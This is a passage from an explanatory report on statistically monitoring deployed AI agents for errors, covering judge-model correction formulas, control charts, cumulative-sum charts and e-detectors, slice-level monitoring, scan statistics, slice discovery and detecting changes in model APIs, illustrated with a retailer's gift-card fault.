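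The design effect formula for repeated tests also applies to panels of judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). Asking the same judge several times can add even less. On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of identical Qwen3 judges, so five votes provide barely more information than one.

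A company might save money by having a cheap judge decide the clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a more expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, a fast model that returns only a verdict and its probability. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing on doubtful cases cut costs, but even with ideal settings it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters that no judge could have known.

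### Correcting a judged error rate

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of the overall error rate if people check some of its work. Write e for the true error rate, s for the share of errors that the judge flags, and f for the share of good conversations that it flags by mistake. Then:

share flagged = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

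In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this 1978 formula and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f.

Suppose an agent makes an error in about one conversation in ten, and the judge flags 1,250 of 10,000 conversations, or 12.5%. Staff review 600 of these 10,000 conversations, chosen at random. They find 60 with errors, of which the judge flagged 48, so s, the share of conversations with errors that it flags, is 80%. Of the 540 good conversations, the judge flagged 27, so f, the share of good conversations that it flags, is 5%. The corrected error rate is (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

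*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler method, which subtracts the average gap between the judge and the reviewers from the share the judge flags. In the sample of 600, the judge flagged 12.5% and the reviewers found errors in 10%, so the gap is 2.5 points and the corrected rate is again 10%.

The judge adds little precision in this example. The 600 reviews alone give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting the gap lowers it to 1.1, which would otherwise take about 760 reviews. The first formula gives a larger standard error, 1.4, because it uses the reviews only to measure the judge's accuracy and not to estimate the error rate directly.

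The first formula has an advantage when the error rate changes. If the true rate doubles to 20% and the judge's s and f stay the same, the judge will flag 20% of conversations. The first formula then correctly gives 20% without any new reviews, while subtracting the old gap gives 17.5%.

Both methods work poorly when errors are rare. At the retailer's 1% error rate, the same judge would flag about 80 conversations with errors and 495 without each day. With 600 reviews, the first formula's estimate would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, three times that of the reviews alone and too large to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. The flags would still help find errors, since one flagged conversation in seven would contain one, compared with one in 100 overall.

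### Right on average, wrong for one slice

The correction assumes that the judge is equally good on every type of question. Suppose the agent gets every gift-card question wrong, and these account for 100 of the 1,000 daily errors in the last example. The judge passes all 100 and flags 800 of the other 900 errors. Its overall s is still 80%, and the corrected overall rate is still 10%.

For the gift-card slice, the share flagged is zero, so the formula gives (0 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or about −7%. An analyst would round that up to zero, even though the true error rate is 100%.

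Judges do vary this much between subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured s − f, the number the formula divides by, for one judge grading one model's answers. (Fiedler defines it for correct answers, but the value is the same.) It was 0.40 in maths and 0.09 in biology, where the data were also compatible with zero, a value at which the judge's verdicts would carry no information. Dividing by 0.09 also makes any error in the flagged share about 11 times as large. In one comparison of two models, using one model's correction for both identified the wrong winner with high confidence.

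One remedy is a separate correction for each slice, which requires enough reviews in each. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels before its software will report statistics from a judge. A random sample of 600 conversations contains only about six gift-card questions, so the retailer would have to deliberately select more.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) measures a judge's bias within each of many groups and at each level of confidence, then adjusts the judge's scores to limit the bias in all of them. This reduced known biases on five benchmarks. However, the method can correct bias only in groups that someone has defined, and the retailer wouldn't define a group for expired gift cards unless it already suspected a problem.

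### Limits on reading conversations

Every correction depends on people reading some conversations, and privacy rules can limit this, as they did during Anthropic's investigation in 2025. Rao and colleagues report similar concerns from their workshops and the literature. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even without names, the times and details of what someone did can reveal who they are.

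Companies can give staff summaries of conversations instead of transcripts, but a summary coarse enough to protect customers may also hide what triggers an error. If the retailer's software reports only topics with at least 50 conversations a day, expired gift cards, which come up in ten, will not appear. Removing personal details from transcripts can also hide a trigger. For example, a filter that deletes payment information would delete the one fact the gift-card errors have in common.

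A judge model can read a conversation and return only a verdict, so that no employee sees the text. But if the judge runs on another company's servers, the retailer is sharing the conversation with that company. The retailer also still needs human labels to measure how accurate the judge is.

If the retailer asks customers for permission to read their conversations and 5% agree, staff can read about three of agent C's 60 gift-card errors each day. Those customers may not be typical, especially if the retailer asks at the end of the conversation, when annoyed customers may be more willing to have someone look into the problem.

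## Detecting a rise in errors

Human reviewers and judge models give the retailer a count of errors each day. Some days the count is high by chance, so the retailer has to decide how high it must be before anyone investigates.

Suppose agent C erred on 0.4% of every type of question before the gift-card rule changed. Afterwards it errs on 60% of gift-card questions and still on 0.4% of everything else, so its overall error rate rises to about 1%. If staff review 500 random conversations a day, they should find about two errors a day before the change and about five after it.

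Daily error counts that small overlap a good deal before and after the change. An alarm set at seven or more errors would sound on only about one day in four after the change, so the retailer would wait a little over four days on average. By then about 250 customers would have had a wrong answer about gift cards. An alarm set at five or more errors would sound after about two days, but it would also sound about once every 19 days when nothing was wrong.

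If staff reviewed 50 gift-card conversations a day instead, they would find about 30 errors on the first day, compared with the usual one every five days. The increase would be obvious without a statistical test. But the retailer would have to be monitoring gift cards already, and before the fault appeared it had no more reason to monitor them than warranties.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

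The alarm at seven comes from a control chart, a tool that factories have used for about a century. The chart has an upper limit three standard deviations above the normal count. For n reviewed conversations and a normal error rate p₀:

upper limit = n × p₀ + 3 × √(n × p₀ × (1 − p₀))

With 500 reviews and a rate of 0.4%, the limit is 2 + 3 × 1.41, or 6.2, so seven is the lowest count that exceeds it. If the counts followed a bell curve, they would exceed the limit by chance about once in 740 days. Small counts have a longer upper tail, so here they exceed it by chance about once in 220 days.

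A control chart treats each day separately, so it stays silent if the count is 5 or 6 for several days in a row. The cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence from successive days. It dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a starting point for monitoring language models too. The chart keeps a running sum S:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + errors today − k)

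The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count that the retailer wants to catch, so S usually falls back to zero on normal days and climbs after a fault. The alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen height h. With k = 3 and h = 6, a run of days might look like this:

| Day | Errors found | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Last day before the fault | 2 | 0 |
| First day of the fault | 5 | 2 |
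| Second day | 4 | 3 |
| Third day | 6 | 6 (alarm) |

The control chart would not have raised an alarm on any of these days. With these settings, the cumulative-sum chart takes 3.6 days on average to detect agent C's fault, by which time about 215 customers have received a wrong answer. It is somewhat faster than the control chart and gives a false alarm about once every 400 days, roughly half as often. The gain is modest because only about five of each day's 500 reviews concern gift cards, and the other 495 contain no information about the fault.

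Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the chart in a more general form:

M today = L × the larger of 1 and M yesterday

L is the probability of today's count with the fault divided by its probability without the fault. For a rise from two errors a day to five, L is 2.5 to the power of the count, divided by e³ (about 20). Taking logarithms turns the product into a running sum with an allowance of 3.27, which the example above rounds to 3. If both error rates are known exactly, no other method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. But the retailer knows its normal rate only roughly and can't know in advance how bad a fault will be.

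### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

An ordinary statistical test assumes a sample size fixed in advance and a single look at the result. A company that monitors an agent looks every day, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the retailer ran a separate test each day at the usual 5% level, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰).

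Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common way of detecting a rise in errors on a stream of graded answers. The method compares the latest window of scores with the normal level and repeats the test whenever a new score arrives. It gave a false alarm 75% of the time on streams where nothing had changed. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, it raised the alarm before the change happened.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that allows for constant checking:

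1. Before release, measure the error rate on a labelled sample and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
2. After release, update a lower limit for the live error rate whenever new labels arrive. This limit has to hold at all times at once, so it is wider than an ordinary one.
3. Sound the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that the alarm ever sounds stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 10%. The tolerance lets the company ignore changes in traffic that do little harm. The labels can arrive late or in batches.

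A test with such a strong guarantee is slow to detect a rise. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the rate before release alone, though the error rate there was much higher than the retailer's. Agent C's overall rate rises by only 0.6 points. When the live rate can drift, the test also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which changes slowly if a fault appears late. After 100 good days at 0.4%, the average would need 100 bad days at 1% to get halfway to 1%.

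In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to detect a rise in errors sooner by adding labels from a model. At each step, their monitor received one answer labelled by a human and 15 labelled only by a model, and it used the human labels to correct the model's bias. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when the monitor used human labels alone. With GPT-4.1, a stronger labelling model, it came at about step 450. The monitor still needed hundreds of human labels, and its settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

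Many of these tests use the same betting argument as the upper limit on unseen error types. Here the gambler bets on each reviewed conversation that the error rate has risen from 0.4% to 1%. An error multiplies the stake by 2.5 (1% ÷ 0.4%), and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.994 (99% ÷ 99.6%). As long as the true rate stays at 0.4%, the bet is fair, so the stake is unlikely ever to grow large, no matter how often anyone checks it.

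But a fair bet still loses slowly on most runs, so after 100 normal days the gambler would have almost nothing left. Once the fault began, the gambler would need more than ten weeks of extra errors to get back to the starting stake. Shin and colleagues' e-detectors solve this by, in effect, starting a new gambler at every step. One version, the formula for M above, tracks the most successful gambler's money, and another adds up all the gamblers' money.

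Starting afresh so often weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually come. But if the alarm level is 200 and the retailer updates the chart daily, false alarms will be at least 200 days apart on average. In the example above, M would be about 115 after the third day, and a fourth day with five errors would take it past the alarm level, to about 560. An alarm level set this way is often cautious for the version that follows the best gambler, and the version that adds up the stakes reaches the same level sooner.

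E-detectors can work without exact knowledge of how the data behave, as long as the normal error rate has a known upper limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends them to cases where the rates before and after the change are both unknown. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, which might suit a company that can tolerate one false alarm per quarter. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to shifts in the data and is also meant to diagnose what caused an alarm.

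All of these methods compare live behaviour with a normal level, which can change when the model does. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, set up a failure monitor on one small model and moved it to another doing the same task. On the new model, the monitor separated failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. It worked well again after Dubey recalibrated it on that model. A retailer that upgrades its agent's model should therefore expect to measure the normal error rate again.

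### Why daily counts vary more than expected

The control chart's formula assumes that every conversation, on every day, has the same chance of going wrong. In live traffic, this is false whenever the trigger share changes. Suppose agent C already has its fault, and customers ask 50 gift-card questions on half of all days and 150 on the other half. Including the 40 or so scattered errors, the agent makes about 70 errors on days with 50 gift-card questions and 130 on days with 150, for an average of 100.

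If the average daily count stayed at 100, the variance would also be about 100 and the standard deviation 10. But the average swings between 70 and 130, which adds 900 (30²) to the variance and raises the standard deviation to about 32. A control chart of all errors with a limit of 130 would raise an alarm on about half of the busy days, or a quarter of all days, even though the agent hadn't changed.

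The problem is much smaller in a sample of 500 reviews, where the average count varies only between 3.5 and 6.5. The variance is then 1.45 times the simple estimate, compared with ten times for the full count. If a retailer replaces its small human-reviewed sample with a judge model that reads everything, the old formula will fit much worse.

Pan and colleagues measure excess variation with a dispersion factor:

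dispersion factor = sum of (count − expected count)² ÷ expected count, divided by the degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are the number of periods minus the number of quantities estimated from the data. The factor is about 1 if the counts vary only by chance. In California's monthly records of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode, it was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. To allow for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues multiply each standard error by the square root of the factor.

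The correction changed one of Pan and colleagues' conclusions. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, and with the simple standard error the decline looked nearly significant. The corrected standard error was about 40% larger, which made the decline indistinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement. Pan and colleagues add that the correction only widens the margins of error and doesn't explain the variation. They also note that comparable field records for AI agents don't yet exist.

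The retailer could widen its control chart in the same way. With a dispersion factor of 10, the limit would rise from 130 to about 195, which would stop most false alarms but also hide many new faults. Charting errors per gift-card question would work better, because that rate stays near 60% on both quiet and busy days, but again the retailer has to know that gift cards matter.

### Watching many slices at once

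A company that doesn't know which slice will fail can monitor all of them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that one popular method of change detection shows when a change happened but not where. Charting each slice separately also narrows down where it happened.

Running many charts produces more false alarms. One chart that gives a false alarm every 220 days is tolerable, but 100 such charts would give one about every two days. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of charts, so each chart needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

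Suppose the traffic of agent C's retailer falls into 100 question types of equal size, one of which is gift cards, and staff spread their 500 daily reviews evenly, five to a type. An alarm could sound whenever at least three of the five reviews for a type find errors. At an error rate of 0.4%, this would cause a false alarm about once in 40 years across all 100 types. After the fault, the alarm would sound for gift cards on 68% of days. The average wait would be about a day and a half, during which about 90 customers would get a wrong answer, compared with 250 for the overall control chart with the same number of reviews.

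Li's experiments support this. Each run had 1,200 graded answers across six topics, and quality fell in one topic after the first 300 answers. A cheap judge scored every answer, but its scores didn't reflect this decline. A better judge scored a sample. When the decline was mild, a single monitor for all topics never detected it, whether the better judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it at the same sampling rates, though not in every run.

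Li ran 30 monitors, one for each combination of six topics and five measures of quality, and used a Bonferroni correction, raising the alarm level from 10 to 300 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10%. Because the evidence multiplies, reaching a level 30 times as high takes only about 2.5 times as much evidence (log 300 ÷ log 10). Shin and colleagues prove that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The retailer could therefore average its 100 charts and apply a single alarm level. This would never raise the alarm later than the Bonferroni correction, and could raise it sooner if several slices got worse together.

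The correction delays detection more when the fault is mild and the slice is small. Suppose a fault raises the error rate on one question type from 0.4% to 5%. If staff do five reviews a day in that slice, they will find an error about every four days. A cumulative-sum chart with 200 days between false alarms would take roughly two weeks to detect the fault if staff monitored only that slice, and roughly four weeks if they monitored 100 slices.

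Splitting the data into finer slices soon leaves too little in each. If the retailer also splits its 100 question types by five languages and four payment methods, it has 2,000 slices, and each gets an average of one review every four days. A judge model can supply more grades, provided it doesn't make the same mistake as the agent. Scan statistics search many overlapping slices together, so the retailer doesn't have to choose a single split in advance.

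*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the larger the rise in errors, the sooner a fault is detected. This is the main reason to track error rates separately for slices, such as questions on one topic. A gift-card fault that raises the overall error rate by 0.6 percentage points raises the rate on gift-card questions by nearly 60 points.

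### Fixed test questions

The retailer could also send its live agent the same 200 questions every night and compare the replies with known answers. A change in what customers ask can't affect the score, and nobody has to read private conversations. The test can reveal a changed model, a bad prompt or a broken tool, but only if one of the questions triggers the fault.

The test would probably miss the outdated help page. Its correct answers came from the rules at the time it was written, so it would keep marking the old gift-card rule as correct until someone updated the answers. Someone who knew to do that would probably have known to update the page too.

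Fixed questions can also be sent too rarely to reach a faulty server. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 at first affected so few requests that a question sent every hour would have taken about five days on average to reach a wrong server, and one odd reply would hardly have worried anyone.

A company can check whether the model itself has changed without sending it realistic questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends just the letter "x" and requests a single token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little from one request to the next, so the method averages them over repeated requests and tests whether the averages have changed. In laboratory tests, it could detect one extra step of training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices,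 compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods tested.

The researchers checked 189 live endpoints (connections through which providers offer models) every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about two per endpoint per year. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, reported the probabilities that the method needs.

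Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get round this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for inputs for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On these "border inputs" it may give either, and even a tiny change to the model can change which one it gives more often. To find them, the researchers send each random input three times and keep those that produce different replies. For most of the live services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

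A test this sensitive will also detect changes that don't affect customers. *You've Changed* (2025) describes another such method and notes that it can't determine why an application has started to behave differently. But the method can help staff decide where to look. If the retailer's gift-card errors jump while the model shows no sign of change, staff should check the documents and tools first.

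Judge models need fixed tests because a change in the judge can look just like a change in the agent. Li's monitor has the judge regrade a fixed set of answers that humans have already scored. The agent doesn't affect these grades, so if they shift, the judge has changed. Li tested this with a real upgrade from one Gemini model to another, which made the grades slightly more generous. With 200 fixed answers and one regraded after every five live ones, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 fixed answers and one regraded after every 20 live ones, it detected the change in only four. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and attributed it to the agent in the other ten.

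### Releasing to a few customers first

Many faults come from new versions of the software, so a company can limit the damage by trying each one on a small share of customers first. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automatic test, run before that step, that uses simulated customers to check whether a version is ready for release.

The trial's required length depends on the trigger share. If a new version errs on 60% of conversations that contain a trigger, the expected number of these errors is the number of conversations × the trigger share × 0.6. One error is weak evidence, since other errors also occur, but three on the same subject are reason to investigate. The table shows how many conversations the trial needs, and how long it takes if the new version gets 5% of the retailer's traffic, or 500 conversations a day.

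| Trigger share | For a 95% chance of at least one such error | For a 95% chance of at least three | Days needed for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1,050 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 10,500 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 105,000 | 210 |

In each row, an average of about six customers get a wrong answer by the end of the longer trial. A staged release can therefore do very little harm, but it is far too slow for rare triggers, since few companies would wait 210 days to finish releasing an update.

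These figures also depend on someone or something recognising every error and grouping the errors by subject. If the retailer compared only the overall error rates of the old and new versions, it would need about 3,000 graded conversations from each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 0.4% rate at the usual 5% significance level. At 500 a day, that would take six days instead of two.

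The retailer should pick the customers for each version at random and run both versions over the same days, so that a promotion or a snowstorm affects both groups equally. Each customer should stay with one version, since a conversation can stretch over several visits. The trial also has to last long enough for slow triggers to occur, such as a customer writing again after two weeks about a missing refund.

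A staged release does not protect against faults that have causes other than the new version. The gift-card page became wrong because the rule changed, so customers on the old and new versions would have received the same wrong answer.

### The Sinch survey of withdrawn agents

When an alarm is serious enough, a company may withdraw its agent altogether. In the survey that Sinch commissioned, 74% of all companies had done so, compared with 81% of those that described their safety controls as fully mature. According to ITPro, more companies cited exposure of customer data as a reason (31%) than hallucinations or risks to the brand (22%), and 16% cited a lack of records for checking what the agent had done.

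Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* argues that companies with better controls withdraw more agents because they detect failures sooner, and that companies with no withdrawals are probably failing just as often without knowing it. This is plausible, given how many errors are silent, but the survey doesn't show it. Companies with mature controls may also run more agents or give them riskier work. Some may have built those controls only after a failure forced them to withdraw an agent. To test its explanation, Sinch would need to know how long each fault had lasted before anyone noticed it.

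Sinch's other evidence on speed is a LinkedIn poll in which half of respondents thought they would need days or weeks to discover a failure, or would hear of it from a customer. The respondents were guessing, and they aren't a representative sample. Sinch also sells to the kind of company it surveyed, so it has an interest in persuading those companies that they need better monitoring. Sinch's survey is reasonable evidence that withdrawals are common, but it can't show whether good monitoring causes them.

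## Finding the trigger and everyone it affected

When an alarm sounds, the retailer knows that errors have increased, but often not what the affected customers have in common. Its staff have a pile of failed conversations, and they need to find the cause and then everyone else it affected. This takes six steps:

1. Describe every conversation by its features, such as topic, language, payment method, documents found, tools used and software version.
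2. Search for slices with more errors than their size would explain.
3. State a candidate trigger precisely enough to test, such as "the customer paid partly with a gift card".
4. Run new trials that change only the candidate trigger.
5. Repair the fault and retest the agent.
6. Search past conversations for other customers who got the same wrong answer.

The list of features has to include things customers don't mention. A customer who asks when her refund will arrive may not say that she paid with a gift card, so that detail appears only in the payment record. The list also has to include technical conditions, such as the kind of server, because some faults affect only one kind.

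### Comparing failures with successes

People who read only failed conversations tend to find popular topics rather than triggers. Suppose 4,000 of the retailer's 10,000 conversations are about delivery, and the agent gets 40 of them wrong. Another 100 are about warranties, and it gets 10 of those wrong. Delivery produces more failures, but its error rate is 1%, compared with 10% for warranties.

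Staff can see such a difference without examining every successful conversation. Each day, Agent C gives about 100 wrong answers, 60 of them about gift cards, and 9,900 right answers, 40 of them about gift cards. If staff compare the 100 failures with 300 randomly chosen successes, they will find gift cards in about 60 of the failures and only about one of the successes. Medical researchers use the same method when they compare patients with a sample of healthy people.

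### When only a combination stands out

Checking one feature at a time can miss a trigger that consists of two. Imagine that the retailer sells in Britain and Ireland and accepts both pounds and euros. Its refund tool makes mistakes when a customer pays in the other country's currency. The table shows the errors in 10,000 conversations:

| | Paid in pounds | Paid in euros | Both currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
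| British address | 19 of 4,800 (0.4%) | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Irish address | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 19 of 4,800 (0.4%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Both countries | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |

An analyst who checked error rates by country and then by currency would find 1% in every group. The problem shows up only when country and currency are combined. Customers who paid in the other country's currency have an error rate about 39 times as high as the rest. Real totals would rarely balance this neatly, but a high error rate in a small combination can easily go unnoticed within two large groups.

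Checking all combinations is hard because their number grows quickly with each added feature. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) count every slice an analyst could make by choosing one or more values of each feature. Four features with five values each give nearly a million slices, and a fifth raises the number to about 29 million.

With so many slices, some will look bad by chance, just as some of agent A's 100 question types did.

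### Scan statistics

Public health researchers have the same problem when they look for clusters of disease on a map. Martin Kulldorff published a general solution in *A spatial scan statistic* (1997). *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010) explains how SaTScan, a program that uses this method, searches for clusters. The program draws circles of many sizes around every place on the map, scores each circle by how surprising its number of cases is, and keeps the highest score.

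The retailer can score slices of conversations in the same way. Write C for the errors in a slice, B for the number expected if errors were spread evenly, and T for all errors. When C is greater than B, Kulldorff's score is:

score = C × log(C ÷ B) + (T − C) × log((T − C) ÷ (T − B))

Otherwise the score is zero. The slice with Irish addresses and payment in pounds has 31 errors where two would be expected, so it scores about 61. The slice with all Irish addresses has 50 errors, exactly the number expected, so it scores zero.

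The program then corrects for having searched so many slices. It scatters the same 100 errors at random over the 10,000 conversations, repeats the whole search, and records the highest score. It does this 999 times. If the real data's highest score beats all 999, the chance of such a result without a real cluster is about one in 1,000. The comparison is fair because each random data set had as many chances to produce a high score as the real data did.

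A company that scans every day needs a stricter standard than the usual 5% level. To show that a result would occur by chance less than once in ten years, it needs many thousands of random data sets per scan. Abrams and colleagues found that they could accurately estimate much smaller probabilities by fitting a Gumbel distribution, a curve for the highest values in repeated samples, to 999 random scores. Fitting a normal curve instead made clusters look more significant than they were.

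The other obstacle is computing time. In *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, Neill (2012) proved that a program can find the highest-scoring set of places without trying every set, for Kulldorff's score and many others. The program sorts the places by their ratio of actual to expected cases, then scores the top one, the top two, and so on. This works because, if the best set left out a place with a higher ratio than one it included, adding the omitted place or dropping the included one would give a score at least as high.

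A feature with five values therefore needs five checks instead of 31. Neill's *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection* reports that the search takes about 40 milliseconds for 97 postcodes in one Pennsylvania county, while trying every set would take about 10²⁰ years. In tests with simulated outbreaks added to real hospital data, a version that searched groups of nearby places detected outbreaks two days sooner than Kulldorff's circles and missed fewer than half as many outbreaks.

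Zhang and Neill extended the method to several features. Their program starts with a slice, finds the best set of values for one feature while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next feature, continuing until the score stops rising. This can fail, depending on the starting slice. In the currency example, a search that starts with all conversations stops at once, because no choice of country or currency alone improves the score. If it starts with only Irish addresses, it picks out pounds in the next step. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes a later version that starts from many random slices, which makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

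Zhang and Neill tried their scan on COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Public debate had focused on race, but in data on 6,172 people the scan found other groups whose risk the program misjudged. Defendants with more than five earlier offences had a predicted reoffending rate of 60% and an actual rate of 72%. After correcting for earlier offences, Zhang and Neill found a group defined by a combination of three features. These were 202 women with minor offences and certain COMPAS scores, whose predicted rate was 38% and actual rate was 21%.

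When Zhang and Neill searched half of a data set for misjudged groups and checked those groups in the other half, the errors were in the same direction but smaller. Part of the highest-scoring slice's score is usually due to luck, so the retailer should estimate that slice's error rate from new conversations.

Scan statistics also depend on assumptions about ordinary variation. If one customer asks the same question ten times, ten errors may reflect one person's problem, and a test that treats errors in different conversations as independent would make that cluster look too significant. Neill suggests comparing scores with scores from past normal periods. But no scan can find a feature that the company hasn't recorded, such as a gift card's expiry date.

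### Finding slices without recorded features

Machine-learning researchers have developed a different search method, called slice discovery, for data without useful labels. The standard example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. It relied on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition, so it often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Hospital records may not indicate which X-rays show a drain.

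*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that inputs with similar meanings have similar lists. The method then groups inputs that have similar embeddings and on which the model makes similar mistakes. Finally, it describes each group with a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's.

Domino was tested on 1,235 cases in which a model did badly on a known slice of the data. It found only 36% of these slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and it named the slice exactly in 35% of cases. The tests used photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and slices of conversations may be easier or harder to find.

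Researchers have since tried to make the results more reliable. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), descriptions like Domino's can be inaccurate because they come from a separate model, not the one that made the errors. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes possible patterns of failure in image recognition, and the program checks them statistically. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Wald and colleagues, a person confirms whether selected errors belong together. On several slices of a task in recognising abusive comments, their program did about as well with 2–10% of the available labels as with all of them.

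According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), most earlier methods dealt with images or a few simple language tasks. For the retailer, the main difficulty is deciding what to convert into numbers. Customers who paid in the other country's currency write much the same messages as everyone else, so a program that sees only the text would group them with everyone else. The input should include account fields and tool results, but these can have little influence on the embedding when the conversation is long.

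### Grouping transcripts with a language model

A language model can also read each conversation, describe it in a sentence and sort the descriptions into groups. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, works roughly like this, and staff see summaries of the groups instead of individual transcripts. Such tools don't need a list of features in advance, and their results are easy to read.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a newer tool specifically for agents. AWS's *How it works* describes two stages. The tool first examines the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, to determine whether something went wrong, at which step and why, even if the session looked successful to the customer. It then groups similar findings at three levels: a broad category such as "hallucinations", a more specific type, and a root cause. Staff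 can see how many sessions each root cause affected and open those sessions.

A company can run the grouping once, for example after a burst of complaints, or every day, week or month. According to AWS's *AgentCore insights*, it can then request a new system prompt to address the problems and compare it with the old one on live traffic. When AWS announced these features in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026), the failure analysis was in preview and the comparison tests were generally available. A new prompt would not fix the retailer's outdated page, though it might hide the problem for a while.

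A root cause in such a report is only a possible cause. A language model asked to explain a failure will usually find an explanation, even for one of agent A's random errors. The report also gives the number of affected sessions without the total they came from. AWS's tool ranks customers' most common requests separately, so staff could combine the two lists to calculate error rates. A better check is to give a language model a mix of failed and successful conversations, without revealing which are which, and ask it to record the same features for each. If "customer was unclear about the order" appears in 30% of both the failed and the successful conversations, it isn't the trigger.

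### Probing the live model

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fastino Labs system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs the repair of small models that do one narrow job. The system tests its explanations for a model's failures before acting on them. It first groups the failures and decides which ones training could fix. For each of these, it writes new inputs designed to cause the same failure and runs them on the live model to see whether the weakness is systematic or due to chance.

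The new inputs depend on the suspected weakness. If the model confuses two kinds of request, the system writes borderline examples of both. If long inputs seem to cause errors, it takes short inputs that the model got right and lengthens them until the model fails. The inputs that cause failures then go into the training data.

One test used CLINC150, a public collection of requests to a digital assistant. A small model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 types and got 453 wrong. The system found that many of the errors followed specific patterns. The model put 39 of the 40 flight status questions it misread into the "time" category, along with 23 of the 26 it misread about how long a replacement bank card would take. Both kinds of question often began with "how long".

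After retraining on 1,254 examples, the model got 450 of the 453 failed requests right, along with 197 of 198 it had previously got right. Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the first is accuracy on all 2,999 requests and the second is accuracy on only the 453 failures. The training data also included corrected versions of failed requests, so the model had seen at least some of the answers. The result shows that retraining fixed known errors, but it is weaker evidence that the model would avoid new ones.

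In a second test, the model had to find names of people, places and organisations in text. Its main weakness was marking words as names when they weren't, and the repair cut failed samples from 2,740 to 821. Both results are for the whole process, so they don't show how much the probing contributed.

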